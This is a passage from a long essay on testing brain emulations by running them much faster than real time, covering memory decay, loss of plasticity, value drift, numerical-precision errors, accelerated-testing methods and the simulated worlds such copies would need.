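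| Type of synapse | Strength of a new memory | Memory lifetime | Rough lifetime with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, changes easily | √N | log N | Half an hour |
| Two strengths, rarely changes | Does not grow with N | √N | 19 years |
| Cascade | √N | √N | 19 years |
| Connected beakers | √N | N/log N | 6 million years |

The last column uses Fusi's arbitrary rate of one new memory a minute and ignores all constant factors, so it is useful only for comparing the models. If the brain's synapses resemble the cascade model, memories may start to disappear within decades, but if they resemble the connected beakers, the number of synapses would set no practical limit on memory over a life of a few centuries.

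The beaker model has another limit that engineers could easily get wrong. Memories fade slowly, as 1/√t, only for as long as the slowest beaker takes to respond, and after that they fade exponentially. Benna and Fusi put this time at about 2<sup>2m+1</sup> for a synapse with *m* beakers. At one memory a minute, that is about 4 years for ten beakers, 64 years for twelve and 1,000 years for fourteen. An emulation with twelve beakers per synapse and one with fourteen would look almost identical in a one-year test, but very different after two centuries. Copying the brain exactly might not help, because evolution had no obvious reason to give people synapses that hold memories for much longer than a human lifespan.

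None of this means that the copy would stop functioning. It would go on forming new memories while losing the oldest, and at 300 it might remember nothing of its biological life. (Whether that counts as damage is a question about criteria.)

These models are also much simpler than human memory. They assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. People learn things that fit with what they already know, and they repeatedly go over important memories, which stores them again. The brain also seems to move memories between regions. Roxin and Fusi (2013), in *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation*, calculate that passing memories from easily changed regions to more rigid ones extends their lifetime in proportion to the number of regions. In a model based partly on the cerebellum, Bhasin, Raymond and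 Goldman (2024), in *Synaptic weight dynamics underlying memory consolidation*, find that this transfer works if the later region steadily accumulates changes in activity at the earlier one.

Much of the brain's memory consolidation probably happens during sleep, when neurons replay past events and prune their synapses. But *Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling* (Iatropoulos, Gerstner and Brea, 2025) describes the mechanisms that preserve some memories for a lifetime as poorly understood. An emulation with a crude model of sleep could therefore pass every memory test in its first month, then forget its past over the following years.

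### Losing the ability to learn

A copy could also keep its old memories but become unable to learn anything new. The best evidence for this comes from artificial neural networks, where researchers call it loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image-recognition networks on a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 examples, and then classified 200 new pictures. Each new task used a different pair, but the tasks did not get harder, so any decline had to come from the network. On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of the new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The results are averages over 30 runs.

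Performance usually rose before it fell, so a short test early on would have shown the network getting better at learning. Dohare and colleagues note that the loss of learning ability may not occur at all over a small number of tasks.

They found the same pattern in a series of 800 tasks with handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled in a new way. Up to a quarter of the network's units stopped responding to anything. The connections of the remaining units grew steadily larger, which tends to slow learning, and the units became more alike. In another experiment, a network controlled a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. The floor and the task had stayed the same, so the failure did not require a changing world.

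Later work suggests that the problem develops more slowly in larger networks but still occurs. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words, on eight languages in turn for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, to see how quickly it learned, and then discarded the copy. This is similar to examining duplicates of an emulation while the main run continues. The two smallest models became worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh. The largest first improved by more than 1.5% and declined later still. Larger models took longer to decline, but the delay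 grew less than in proportion to their size. The loss also appeared when the languages were mixed together from the start.

Loss of plasticity also depends on how abruptly the world changes. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, blended each task into the next and found much less loss. They explain that a sudden change leaves the network stuck in a poor solution, whereas after a small change the old solution is still close to a good one. This is encouraging, since human lives mostly change gradually. But Dohare and colleagues also tested very small networks on a problem that changed slowly, and those networks still got worse. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports only a limited loss when language models learn several tasks in turn, though that experiment was not meant to represent a long life of learning.

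It is hard to say how much of this applies to brains. These networks learn by backpropagation, which works out the error at the output and passes corrections back through every layer. Fusi notes that it is difficult to see how a biological brain could do this. There is also no sensible way to convert 2,000 picture tasks into years of human life. The remedies may apply to brains better than the numbers do. Dohare and colleagues could keep networks learning, apparently indefinitely, by continually resetting a few of the least-used units to random values. In one experiment, they reset about one unit in a layer of 512 for every 200 updates. Keeping all the connection weights small while adding small random changes to them also helped.

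Brains renew themselves by forming new synapses and removing unused ones. An emulation would lose this source of renewal if its wiring stayed as it was on the day of the scan and only the connection strengths changed. It might learn normally for years before anyone noticed the difference. The risk is greater for a hybrid that relies on machine learning, because it could inherit this fault directly.

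### Mental rigidity

Hanson expects even a good emulation to wear out mentally. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he estimates that emulations could have useful careers of perhaps a subjective century before having to retire to a slower speed. A test running 1,000 times faster than real time would reach that age in about 37 days. His estimate concerns how long emulations can compete for work, so a copy past that age might still be sane and enjoy its life, which would make the decline more disappointing than disastrous for someone who uploaded to go on living.

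Hanson bases his argument on software. Large programs tend to become harder to change as programmers modify them, until starting again takes less work. If that is true of complex adaptive systems in general, learning would make a mind less flexible, even in a healthy brain.

The computer scientist Lemire, in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, disagrees with Hanson. His main counterexample is Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. When he wrote, it had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers and had become far more flexible than the original. Lemire attributes this to modularity, which lets programmers change one part without upsetting the rest. He thinks brains are modular too, since a stroke can take away someone's ability to read and leave most other abilities intact. He also objects that Hanson offers no mechanism, and that if software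 aged this way, someone should be able to measure its age and find that heavily modified programs grow old faster.

Lemire is right that the decline isn't inevitable for software, but Linux is an optimistic comparison for an uploaded mind, because thousands of engineers inspect it, test each change and undo the ones that go wrong. Nobody does this for a brain, which modifies itself as it learns. Linux is also one of the survivors. Lemire says that most software is hardly used and that the best projects attract the most work.

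Hanson's position also has more support from known mechanisms now than when Lemire wrote. Dohare and colleagues' artificial networks became less able to learn because of their earlier learning. Benna and Fusi's beaker model shows a similar effect in biological synapses. They strengthened one synapse 5 times and then weakened it once, and strengthened another 50 times and then weakened it twice. The first synapse stayed weaker, but the second soon recovered most of its strength, because the repeated strengthening had filled the slower beakers, which then refilled the first beaker. Someone who has done the same work in the same way for a century might find it similarly hard to change. Because this rigidity would come from repetition, a more varied life might prevent it.

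Nobody can tell how much of old people's inflexibility comes from experience alone. As Lemire points out, older brains also lose neurons and connections and become inflamed, and older people may have less reason to learn new skills when they can already earn a living with what they know. An emulation without bodily ageing would let researchers separate these causes for the first time, which is one of the better scientific reasons for a long run.

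### Changing values

A copy with excellent memory and reasoning might still come to want different things. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a report on how long future institutions could preserve fixed goals, lists four typical causes of change in people's values: changes in their biological condition (such as hunger), aging, pressure from other people, and new facts or arguments.

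An emulation would be more exposed to some of the four than to others. The operators could keep a simulated body well fed, and the effects of aging would depend on which bodily processes the model includes. Social pressure and new arguments depend on who the copy talks to and what it reads. A copy that lives alone with a fixed library may keep its values for 300 years because nothing challenged them.

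Finnveden and colleagues explain that error correction can keep stored data intact and make sure that a program runs correctly, but that correct processing may still change an upload's values. People's values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and patterns of thought rather than stored separately from everything else they know, so learning about something else can change them. The concepts behind a value can also shift. Someone who promises always to protect human beings may mean something different by "human being" after a century among uploads.

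A short test would probably miss a gradual change in values, because each step may be small and the copy may have good reasons for it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long such a change would take. Human lives offer some guidance for up to about a century, but they don't separate the effects of time from those of ageing and changing social roles. A long run could show how readily a particular person's values change, but it would be a poor guide to where they end up, because the emulation in service will meet different people and arguments.

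Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution facing an important decision could start a fresh copy from the original state, tell it what it needs to know and ask for its judgement. This remedy resembles the short-lived copies that Shulman proposed in 2010. It suits an adviser, but not a job that depends on decades of accumulated experience.

### Small errors in the model

Every emulation will leave something out. Linssen and Koene list many things that affect how neurons compute and learn, including glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), dozens of neurotransmitters and neuromodulators, and genes switching on and off. Leaving out one of them may have an effect too small to notice, but many such omissions could together matter a great deal. Linssen and Koene compare the small individual effects with the genetics of intelligence, where studies of more than 200,000 people have found hundreds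 of relevant places in the genome, each with a tiny influence.

Small errors add up faster over time if they all push in the same direction. A thousand random errors of equal size partly cancel, so their total is typically about 32 times the size of one error (the square root of 1,000). If they all push in the same direction, the total is 1,000 times the size of one error. Errors can also compound. Suppose a missing hormone makes synapses grow 1% stronger each year than they should. After a month the excess would be less than 0.1%, which no examiner would notice. After 300 years the synapses would be about 20 times as strong as they should be.

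That example assumes that nothing corrects the error. Homeostatic plasticity would correct some errors, since it pulls a neuron back to its usual firing rate whatever disturbed it. But it can't correct an error in the target rate itself, or in something that no process regulates. The dangerous omissions are therefore not necessarily the largest ones, because a tiny error that keeps growing is much more dangerous than one that stays at 5%.

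The beaker model gives a more realistic example. Benna and Fusi found that it tolerates surprisingly large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, but that an imbalance between strengthening and weakening can drastically reduce memory performance. They suggest a possible connection with early Alzheimer's disease, in which weakening becomes more effective than strengthening. Fusi adds that an imbalance makes all memories fainter but hardly changes how quickly they fade. Because a memory in this model fades as 1/√t, one that starts half as strong becomes irretrievable in a quarter of the time. Memories that should have lasted 80 years would last 20, but a test of whether the copy remembers last week might show nothing wrong.

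Adding detail does not always make an emulation safer in the long run. The molecules that record a change in a synapse last from a few hours to a few months, according to Fusi, so the brain has to pass their state on to new ones. In one proposed mechanism, a new molecule of a certain protein becomes active if most of the existing ones are active. A simple emulation that stores the strength of a synapse as a number does not need to copy this state. A more detailed one that replaces the molecules but copies their state slightly wrongly could lose its memories within months. Engineers can also introduce slow errors by reducing computation, for instance by using longer update steps to make the run faster.

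### Should an emulation age?

Some of these omissions would be deliberate. Lemire notes that someone who reaches 90 has about a one in three chance of dementia. An emulation that reproduced the ageing of cells and blood vessels would almost certainly break down long before age 300, and testers would learn little except that human brains wear out. People who upload would not want to develop dementia either. Linssen and Koene likewise suggest that copying some biological limits, such as the finite supply of oxygen in the blood, may be undesirable.

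Ageing is hard to leave out because the processes that damage a brain overlap with those that maintain it. Losing neurons is harmful, but normal learning involves removing unused synapses. Hormones also change with age, and a person's interests and values may change with them. If engineers hold hormones at the level of a healthy 35-year-old, they may prevent some of what people would regard as growing up, as well as some decline. Nobody knows whether keeping hormones at that level for three centuries would be healthy, because no human has ever lived that long.

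The choice of whether to simulate ageing also affects what the test can show. An emulation should follow the same rule as the original brain, and that rule includes ageing. A version designed not to age departs from the original a little more each decade. If it behaves strangely at 150, the engineers will have no human of that age to compare it with, so they may not be able to tell whether they copied the brain badly or whether healthy minds become strange by that age.

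Testers could reduce the problem by building two versions from the same scan. They could run the first with biological ageing up to about 90 and compare its memory and reasoning with records of how people usually age. A decline at roughly the normal rate would be evidence that the model is accurate, although people vary so much that a match for one person would be weak evidence. The second version, without ageing, would be used for the long run. It would share most of the first version's equations, but human records could not confirm that the engineers had removed the right equations.

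## When does a fast run predict a slow one?

A fast run predicts a slow one exactly when the computer does the same calculations in both and only the waiting time between them differs. If the operators also gain speed by having the computer do fewer or cruder calculations, the fast copy is a slightly different mind, and its history is useful only if the differences don't affect what the operators want to know.

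### Why speed alone changes nothing

Suppose that the brain, body and world all run on one digital computer, with no outside contact except inputs written in advance. Let *s*<sub>n</sub> be the complete contents of memory after *n* update steps, *u*<sub>n</sub> the prepared input at that step, and *r*<sub>n</sub> the random numbers that the program draws. The program's code is a fixed rule *F* that gives the next state:

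s<sub>n+1</sub> = F(s<sub>n</sub>, u<sub>n</sub>, r<sub>n</sub>).

Two runs with the same code, starting state, inputs and random numbers must agree after the first step. They then begin the second step in the same state, so they agree after that one too, and so on through all 95 trillion steps of a 300-year test. (A computer can reproduce the same random numbers because it normally generates them from a seed by a formula.) The rule for computing each step doesn't use wall-clock time, so the speed of the run doesn't affect the result. If the fast copy loses its temper on a particular day in its 212th year, a slow copy would lose its temper on the same simulated day. This guarantee is the best argument for the method, and no test of a physical product offers a comparable one.

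Neuroscientists already set simulated time and computing time separately. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018) describes running the cortical microcircuit model on SpiNNaker, a machine with thousands of small processors that was designed for real-time use. Each update originally took 1 millisecond and represented 1 millisecond of biology. If each update still takes 1 millisecond but represents only 0.1 milliseconds, the network runs ten times slower than real time.

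The same work shows that speed can still affect the results. The microcircuit has about ten times as many synapses per neuron as SpiNNaker's designers had assumed, so the processors needed more time for each step. The group got reliable results only at 2 milliseconds of wall-clock time per 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, which is 20 times slower than real time. At higher speeds the processors could drift out of step with each other, and SpiNNaker drops spikes that reach a processor when it has been busy for too long. The rule *F* would then depend on how fast the operators ran the machine. A computer that waits for its slowest processor before starting the next step avoids this but runs more slowly.

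Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a tiny number to a large one may leave the large one unchanged. Adding many tiny numbers together first can give a different total. On a parallel machine, the order in which spikes reach a neuron may depend on network traffic, so two runs of the same program could differ in the last digit. Engineers can prevent this by sorting the inputs or by using whole-number arithmetic, where order doesn't matter as long as the total fits in the available space.

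The operators can check whether they have succeeded by running one simulated day at both speeds and comparing the resulting memory states bit by bit. If every bit matches, they can also replay any part of the long run. For example, if the copy breaks down in its eightieth year, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint and watch the breakdown again at a slower speed.

### Why chaos rules out an exact forecast

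The emulation in service will talk to different people and do different work from the test copy, so it will receive different inputs. Because of chaos, that is enough to end the exact match. NEST's *Questions and answers about precise neurons*, part of the documentation for a widely used brain simulation program, explains that minor differences in how computers represent spike times lead to completely different spike sequences after a short time. Reordering the terms of a formula has the same effect.

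More precise arithmetic hardly helps keep two runs together. Suppose the gap between them doubles every 10 milliseconds. Standard double precision has a relative rounding error of about 2<sup>−53</sup>, so after 53 doublings, or roughly half a second, the gap is as large as the signal. Quadruple precision takes twice the memory and delays this by only another 0.6 seconds. Even one extra word of conversation creates a much larger initial gap than rounding error does.

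Specialists therefore compare simulations statistically. Van Albada and colleagues ran the microcircuit for ten simulated seconds and measured how often neurons fired, how irregular the intervals between spikes were, and how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated. They compared the spread of each measure with its spread in a more accurate simulation, rather than trying to match individual spikes.

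Within a few years of a long test, the test copy and the emulation in service will have had different friendships and accidents. The run can therefore help estimate how likely depression is for someone who starts from the same checkpoint, but it can't show whether the emulation in service will become depressed in year 140. To make that estimate, the operators would need to run several copies with different random numbers and different lives, because a single run shows only one possible outcome.

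Some outcomes are still easy to predict. If a missing hormone makes every synapse grow steadily stronger, almost every copy will suffer from it, whatever happens in its life. But a breakdown that requires a bereavement and an illness in the same month may occur in one copy out of fifty. Fast runs are therefore much better at finding faults built into the model than at finding rare misfortunes.

### Longer steps and simpler neurons

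When the dynamics are chaotic, a small numerical error may be harmless, because no simulation can reproduce the exact spikes anyway. According to NEST's documentation, there is in general no reason to consider a more precise run of such a system more correct, provided that the averages of interest stay the same. But some shortcuts do change those averages.

Lengthening the update step is the obvious way to save computation. Many programs check only at the end of each step whether a neuron has fired. If two neurons cross their thresholds 0.06 milliseconds apart but within the same step, the program sends both spikes at the same instant. Their targets receive one combined input and become more likely to fire together. Linssen and Koene cite 2010 work by Hanuschkin and colleagues on this artificial synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get shorter.

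NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations* demonstrates the effect with 128 neurons that all excite one another. It measures synchrony as

Σ = (variance of the average voltage) / (average variance of the individual voltages).

Σ is 1 if all the neurons rise and fall together and about 1/128 if they are independent, because independent fluctuations mostly cancel in the average. The demonstration runs the network once with spikes fixed to the ends of steps and once with a method that estimates when each spike occurred within its step. Estimating spike times removes the artificial synchrony but takes extra computation.

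Artificial synchrony would be especially harmful in a test that lasts for centuries, because Hebbian learning would gradually turn errors in spike timing into errors in wiring. Longer time steps also hide the order of spikes, which many learning rules depend on. With a step of 1 millisecond, a simulation may treat spikes 0.4 milliseconds apart as simultaneous.

More detailed neuron models need shorter time steps. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* describes a model of a cell from the striatum, a region deep in the brain, that includes the sharp electrical changes during a spike. The results were wrong with a step of 0.05 milliseconds. The voltage curve began to take the right shape at 0.03 milliseconds, and the final simulations used 0.005. At a speed-up of 1,000, the computer would have 5 nanoseconds to calculate each of those final steps.

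Few engineers could meet that target, so they would probably simplify the neurons. Linssen and Koene explain that a detailed model may divide one cell into thousands of compartments, and that merging them gradually increases the error. There is no established rule for how many compartments are enough, so modellers choose a number by checking, for instance, whether the simplified cell responds correctly to various patterns of incoming spikes. This is reasonable for most research, but a cell that passes such a test could still learn slightly differently over ten years.

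Leaving out slow processes is the most damaging simplification. Without lasting plasticity, a network retains traces of its past only for as long as its slowest remaining variable does, perhaps a few seconds. A run of three hundred years is then little more than a billion ten-second runs in a row. The copy could not drift as a learning mind would, so its stability would not show that a learning mind would stay stable. Current models are still close to this simplification. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most of them leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons respond, and that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs.

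### When rounding stops a slow process

Lower numerical precision saves memory and makes a simulation faster, and it can remove a slow process without anyone deciding to leave it out. Suppose a variable *x* moves gradually towards a target value with time constant *τ*, which is roughly how long it takes to cover most of the distance. At each update step of length *Δt*, the program adds

(target − x) × Δt/τ.

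Suppose the program stores *x* in single precision, a common 32-bit format. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2<sup>−23</sup> apart, or about 0.00000012. If the program tries to add less than half that distance, the result rounds back to the old value. For a variable that is a full unit from its target, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, this happens when

τ > 0.1 ms × 2<sup>24</sup> ≈ 1,678 seconds,

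or about 28 minutes. Any slower process never moves. The program computes a change at every step and throws it away every time, so after 300 years *x* has exactly the value it started with.

Faster processes can stop too early. With a time constant of 10 minutes, *x* starts moving but gets stuck about 0.36 short of its target, because each step shrinks as *x* gets closer, until it is too small to change *x*. In half precision, a 16-bit format, any process with a time constant above about 0.2 seconds would freeze.

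Many of the processes that matter in a long test, including most homeostatic plasticity, take hours or days. If rounding freezes one that slowly wears the mind down, the copy looks more stable than it is. If it freezes one that slowly repairs damage, the copy may break down when an accurate version would not. Either way, the run can look normal for the first few simulated minutes, when programmers are most likely to check it.

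The problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. Double precision raises the limit to about 28,000 years. The program could instead update slow variables once per simulated second, which raises the single-precision limit to 194 days, or add up the tiny changes separately until they are large enough to change the stored value. It could also round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. But each remedy uses some extra memory or computation, and an emulation would have to apply it to trillions of synapses.

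SpiNNaker rounds synaptic strengths because it stores each one in 16 bits, not all of which are available for the fraction. Van Albada and colleagues explain that a typical excitatory strength of 0.0878 nanoamperes becomes 0.0869 or 0.0859, depending on the receiving population, which is about 1% or 2% too low. Cutting off the extra digits gives these figures, and it always makes a number smaller. This hardly mattered in their network, and SpiNNaker's accuracy was similar to NEST's, but they ran the network for ten seconds with fixed synapses. If a program cut off digits every time a synapse changed, the errors would accumulate in one direction.

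They also note that the memory used to add up a neuron's inputs can overflow if too many spikes arrive at once. The group left a safety margin but still expected overflows in long simulations, and the software counts them. Operators of a 300-year test would need such a counter, because otherwise they might mistake a fault in the machine for one in the mind.

Analogue chips raise a different problem, because they have no exact digital state to repeat. Their electrical noise varies from moment to moment and may partly average out. But a circuit that makes one neuron 3% too excitable will do so for the whole run, and another wafer will have different faults in different places. A test on one wafer therefore predicts how the emulation would do on that wafer. The operators would have to repeat the test on several wafers to learn how it would do on others.

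Many of these errors matter less if the emulation in service runs exactly the same program as the test copy. If rounding freezes a process in both, the emulation is defective, but the test still shows fairly well how a person with that defect would live. The prediction fails when operators test a fast version and then put a slower, more accurate one into service. Unfortunately, they have good reason to do this, because tests have to run fast and customers will want accuracy.

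### How engineers speed up tests of ordinary products

Manufacturers have long had to predict years of wear from short tests. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years. Engineers can shorten such a test by using the product more often or by putting it under more stress.

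One washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, half the bearings would fail within about ten months. The acceleration factor, which is life in normal use divided by life in the test, is 14. This calculation works only if a product lasts for the same number of uses at either rate, and some don't. A toaster, for example, has to cool down between uses, or heat builds up and changes how long it lasts. Some parts of copying machines survive more copies when they print faster, so a faster test would make them look more durable than they are.

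Heat is a common form of extra stress because it speeds up chemical reactions. The usual formula, named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius, gives the acceleration factor as

AF = exp[11,605 × E × (1/T<sub>use</sub> − 1/T<sub>test</sub>)],

where the temperatures are in kelvins and *E*, the activation energy, measures in electronvolts how strongly the reaction depends on temperature. Escobar and Meeker apply it to an electronic part held together with adhesive, which normally works at 50 °C and which engineers test at 120 °C. If *E* is 0.5, the factor is 24.5. Past experience only narrowed *E* to between 0.4 and 0.6, however, which gives factors from 12.9 to 46.4. A thousand hours in the oven could represent anything from a year and a half to more than five years of use.

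The test must also cause the same kind of failure as normal use. In one study of light-emitting diodes, the harshest combination of heat and current produced a new kind of failure. The engineers at first included those results and calculated physically impossible lifetimes. *Role of Failure-Mechanism Identification in Accelerated Testing* (2006) criticizes how often people have run accelerated tests on electronics without checking this condition. Meeker and Escobar (1998), in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, likewise raise serious concerns about predicting lifetime under normal use from harsher or more frequent use.

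A fast emulation is most like the washing machine, with update steps in place of loads. If the computer only takes the same steps sooner, the acceleration factor is exactly the speed-up, and nobody has to estimate it. Escobar and Meeker quote a warning from R. A. Evans, who accepted factors of about 10 but wrote that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". He was thinking of physical products, where a larger factor means a longer extrapolation. For an emulation, his warning applies only to the part of the speed-up that comes from shortcuts. If operators reach a speed-up of 1,000 by using hardware that is 100 times faster and cutting the computation per simulated second to a tenth, they have to justify only the factor of 10.

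Operators could also save time by making each simulated year more eventful. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list ignoring idle time as a common mistake in tests that use a product more often than normal. In a life, the obvious idle time is sleep and boredom, which an operator might want to cut. But the copy might then fail from lack of sleep, which would tell the operator little about how it ages.

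Extra hardship is even harder to interpret because there is no Arrhenius formula for minds, so nobody knows how many quiet decades are equivalent to one year of war. Engineers also use very harsh tests to find weak points rather than to predict a lifetime, and a copy that broke down under extreme conditions could reveal a fault worth correcting. Engineers still have to ask whether a fault found this way could occur in normal use. Escobar and Meeker mention a costly effort to remove a fault that would never have occurred there.

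### Coverage

The washing machine test works because loads of laundry wear out the bearing. A cabinet that rusts in damp air would hardly age in those ten months, however many loads the engineers ran. A test covers each possible failure only to the extent that it includes that failure's cause.

For a failure that depends on accumulated exposure, a rough measure is

coverage = exposure during the test / exposure during the planned service.

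Suppose a copy lives through 300 simulated years at 1,000 times real time, in a quiet house where it stores a tenth as many new memories as it would at work. Rounding in the simulation has stopped one slow process. The operators then plan to run an accurate version at ordinary speed for 300 years.

| Possible failure | What it depends on | Coverage | Years of service covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual strengthening of synapses | Simulated time | 1 | 300 |
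| Loss of old memories | Number of new memories | 0.1 | 30 |
| Seizure after an intense experience | Severity of experiences | 0 | None |
| Damage from the frozen process | Simulated time, if the process runs | 0 | None |
| Hardware faults | Calendar time | 0.001 | 0.3 |

Averaging the coverage figures would be a mistake, because a copy can do very well on the first row and still leave the operators ignorant about the third. Where a row's coverage is zero, more simulated time doesn't help, and the operators would have to change the copy's life or correct the program.

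Many mild events may not add up to one severe event, so severity needs separate treatment. Escobar and Meeker give the example of metal that cracks after repeated heating and cooling. For some metals, the number of cycles to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the temperature range. A 10-degree swing then does only a hundredth of the damage of a 100-degree swing, and below some threshold a swing may do almost none. If minds have similar thresholds, three centuries of small annoyances would not test how the copy handles a disaster.

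### Could anyone detect small errors that all point one way?

Coverage depends on the operators knowing which processes to look for, and they may not know that a shortcut has altered one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discussed this problem in *Faithful simulation* (2016), on the website Arbital. He imagines a process that would produce valuable information if it ran for long enough, and asks how a computer could simulate it faster and still get a result nearly as valuable. His example is a human brain that an AI scans and runs as an upload.

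Since chaos makes a perfect copy impossible, some errors have to be acceptable. Yudkowsky would like to check only small pieces of the brain, up to perhaps two neighbouring columns of cortex, and infer that the whole is sound, partly because checking whole brains could mean creating and ending millions of people. But small pieces can all pass while the whole goes wrong. If some simulated synapses release slightly too much serotonin and others slightly too little, the errors largely cancel. If every synapse releases slightly too much, the person could become a psychopath even though each synapse may be within the normal range of variation.

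Better statistics would catch some errors of this kind. If synapses naturally vary by 30% and the simulation makes all of them 0.1% too strong, no test of a single synapse could detect the bias. The average of *n* synapses has a random error of 30%/√n, so with about 810,000 of them the bias would be three times the random error and fairly clear. But this works only for quantities that someone thought to average. Other errors might cancel in every simple average and still combine to make the person more mistrustful, for example.

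Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an examiner could look for differences without knowing in advance what they were. The simulation would be good enough if an examiner as capable as its builder could not tell it from the real system by its inputs and outputs. The examiner judges whether the behaviour could have come from the real system, so a simulation of a chaotic system can pass without reproducing one particular future. Christiano guessed that a powerful examiner would probably learn to notice any difference that mattered, and that Yudkowsky would think this too hard to count on.

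Yudkowsky (2016) was less pessimistic than Christiano had guessed. He called the approach promising but described three ways it might fail. If the AI only has to know of no differences between the simulation and the original, it might, in effect, avoid learning about inconvenient ones. Tests of cortical columns might miss small errors that add up to an 80% chance of schizophrenia. And an equally capable examiner might always be able to tell the simulation from the original, especially if the simulation ran fast enough to be worthwhile, in which case good and bad simulations would both fail the test.

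A later reply in Arbital's *Faithful simulation* thread, apparently by Christiano, accepts the last of these as a big problem but notes that it doesn't arise for some processes, such as those that output a single bit. The reply also raises the opposite worry, that a capable examiner might not recognise a poor simulation. If the real system hides an encrypted message in its output and the simulation produces random noise instead, nobody without the key can tell the difference.

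The point about a single bit considerably strengthens the case for the fast-run test. Operators deciding whether to rely on an emulation need answers to a few coarse questions, such as whether the person can still learn and reason at 300, and don't need its spikes to be indistinguishable from a brain's. A simulation could fail Christiano's standard badly and still give the right probabilities for those answers.

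A fast run of whole people is also a good way to detect the error in the schizophrenia example. Fewer than about one person in a hundred develops schizophrenia in their lifetime. If an error raised the risk to 80%, about eight copies out of ten would become ill, which would be obvious without subtle statistics. The run would show that something was wrong, though not which synapses were responsible. It would work only if the fast version contained the same error as the version in service.

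Examiners could test that directly by comparing the fast version of an emulation with the accurate one. Operators could take checkpoints from the fast run at ages 50, 100, 150 and so on, continue several copies from each in both versions for one simulated year, and ask examiners to tell the two groups apart. The accurate copies can all run at once, so if they run in real time, the test adds about a year to the project. It would work if the fast version differs in step length or numerical precision, but not if it uses simplified neurons, because its checkpoints would lack some of the variables that the detailed version needs.

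The comparison would still miss an error too small to notice within a year. If the examiners can only detect differences of 1% or more in the strength of synapses, they will miss a bias of 0.5% a year at every age they check. If nothing corrects it, the synapses in the fast run would be about four and a half times as strong as they should be after 300 years.

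## What must the simulated world contain?

A fast run tests a mind together with its surroundings. A copy may break down because the emulation is faulty or because its life was unbearable, and it may stay well only because its life was easy. The operators have to supply nearly all of that life, because a copy running at 1,000 times real time can't take part in the ordinary world.

### The outside world is too slow

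At a speed-up of 1,000, one day outside lasts 2.7 years for the copy. If somebody outside takes two seconds to answer a question, the copy waits 33 minutes. A weekly newspaper from outside arrives every 19 years, and a three-month war there lasts 250 years.

The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares uploads running 365 times faster than real time to people shut in a room from a Japanese cartoon, where a year passes inside for every day outside. To an upload at that speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take more than six minutes. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that computers seem slower to a fast upload. At 1,000 times real time, a modern 3-gigahertz processor would seem to run at 3 megahertz, roughly the speed of a home computer in the early 1980s.

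Unlike the people in the room, an emulation can slow down for a conversation, but this soon uses up the time that the test was supposed to save. If the copy spends a fraction *p* of its life at ordinary speed and the rest at speed-up *S*, the speed-up of the whole run is

1 / (p + (1 − p)/S),

which can never exceed 1/p. (Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.) One hour a week of live conversation would stretch a 300-year test from 110 days to about 2.1 years. The friend outside would talk for an hour, take a ten-minute break and find the copy a week older. There would be more than 15,000 of these conversations, so the friend would have to be several people working in shifts.

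Live contact can therefore be an occasional treat at most, and the simulated world has to supply everything else.

### A body and senses

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an adequate simulated environment, which gives an emulation enough input to act and lets researchers evaluate it, and a convincing one, which the emulation could hardly tell from reality. In 2008 they thought game engines could probably already provide an adequate environment, though only for sight and sound. They expected a person to find such an environment confining or lacking in sensation. They wrote that a convincing one might be necessary if long-term mental well-being was at stake, and in a 300-year test it would be.

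Simulating a convincing world takes much less computing power than simulating a brain. The figures below are Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for one person in real time.

| What the computer simulates | Trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|
| Muscles of the whole body | About 100 |
| Sound in a room two metres each way | Up to 16 |
| Realistic vision | 518–1,037, probably an overestimate |
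| Convincing world for all the senses | Several hundred |
| Brain, as a network of simple spiking neurons | 1 million |
| Brain, with the electrical detail of each cell | 10 billion |

At a speed-up of 1,000, the world would need several hundred thousand trillion operations per second. That is a sizeable share of the capacity of El Capitan, an American supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues put at 1.74 million trillion. It is also under a thousandth of what even the simpler brain would need at the same speed. Programmers can also leave out a lot of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people accept a 20% change in an object's length when they aren't looking directly at it, and 3% when they are.

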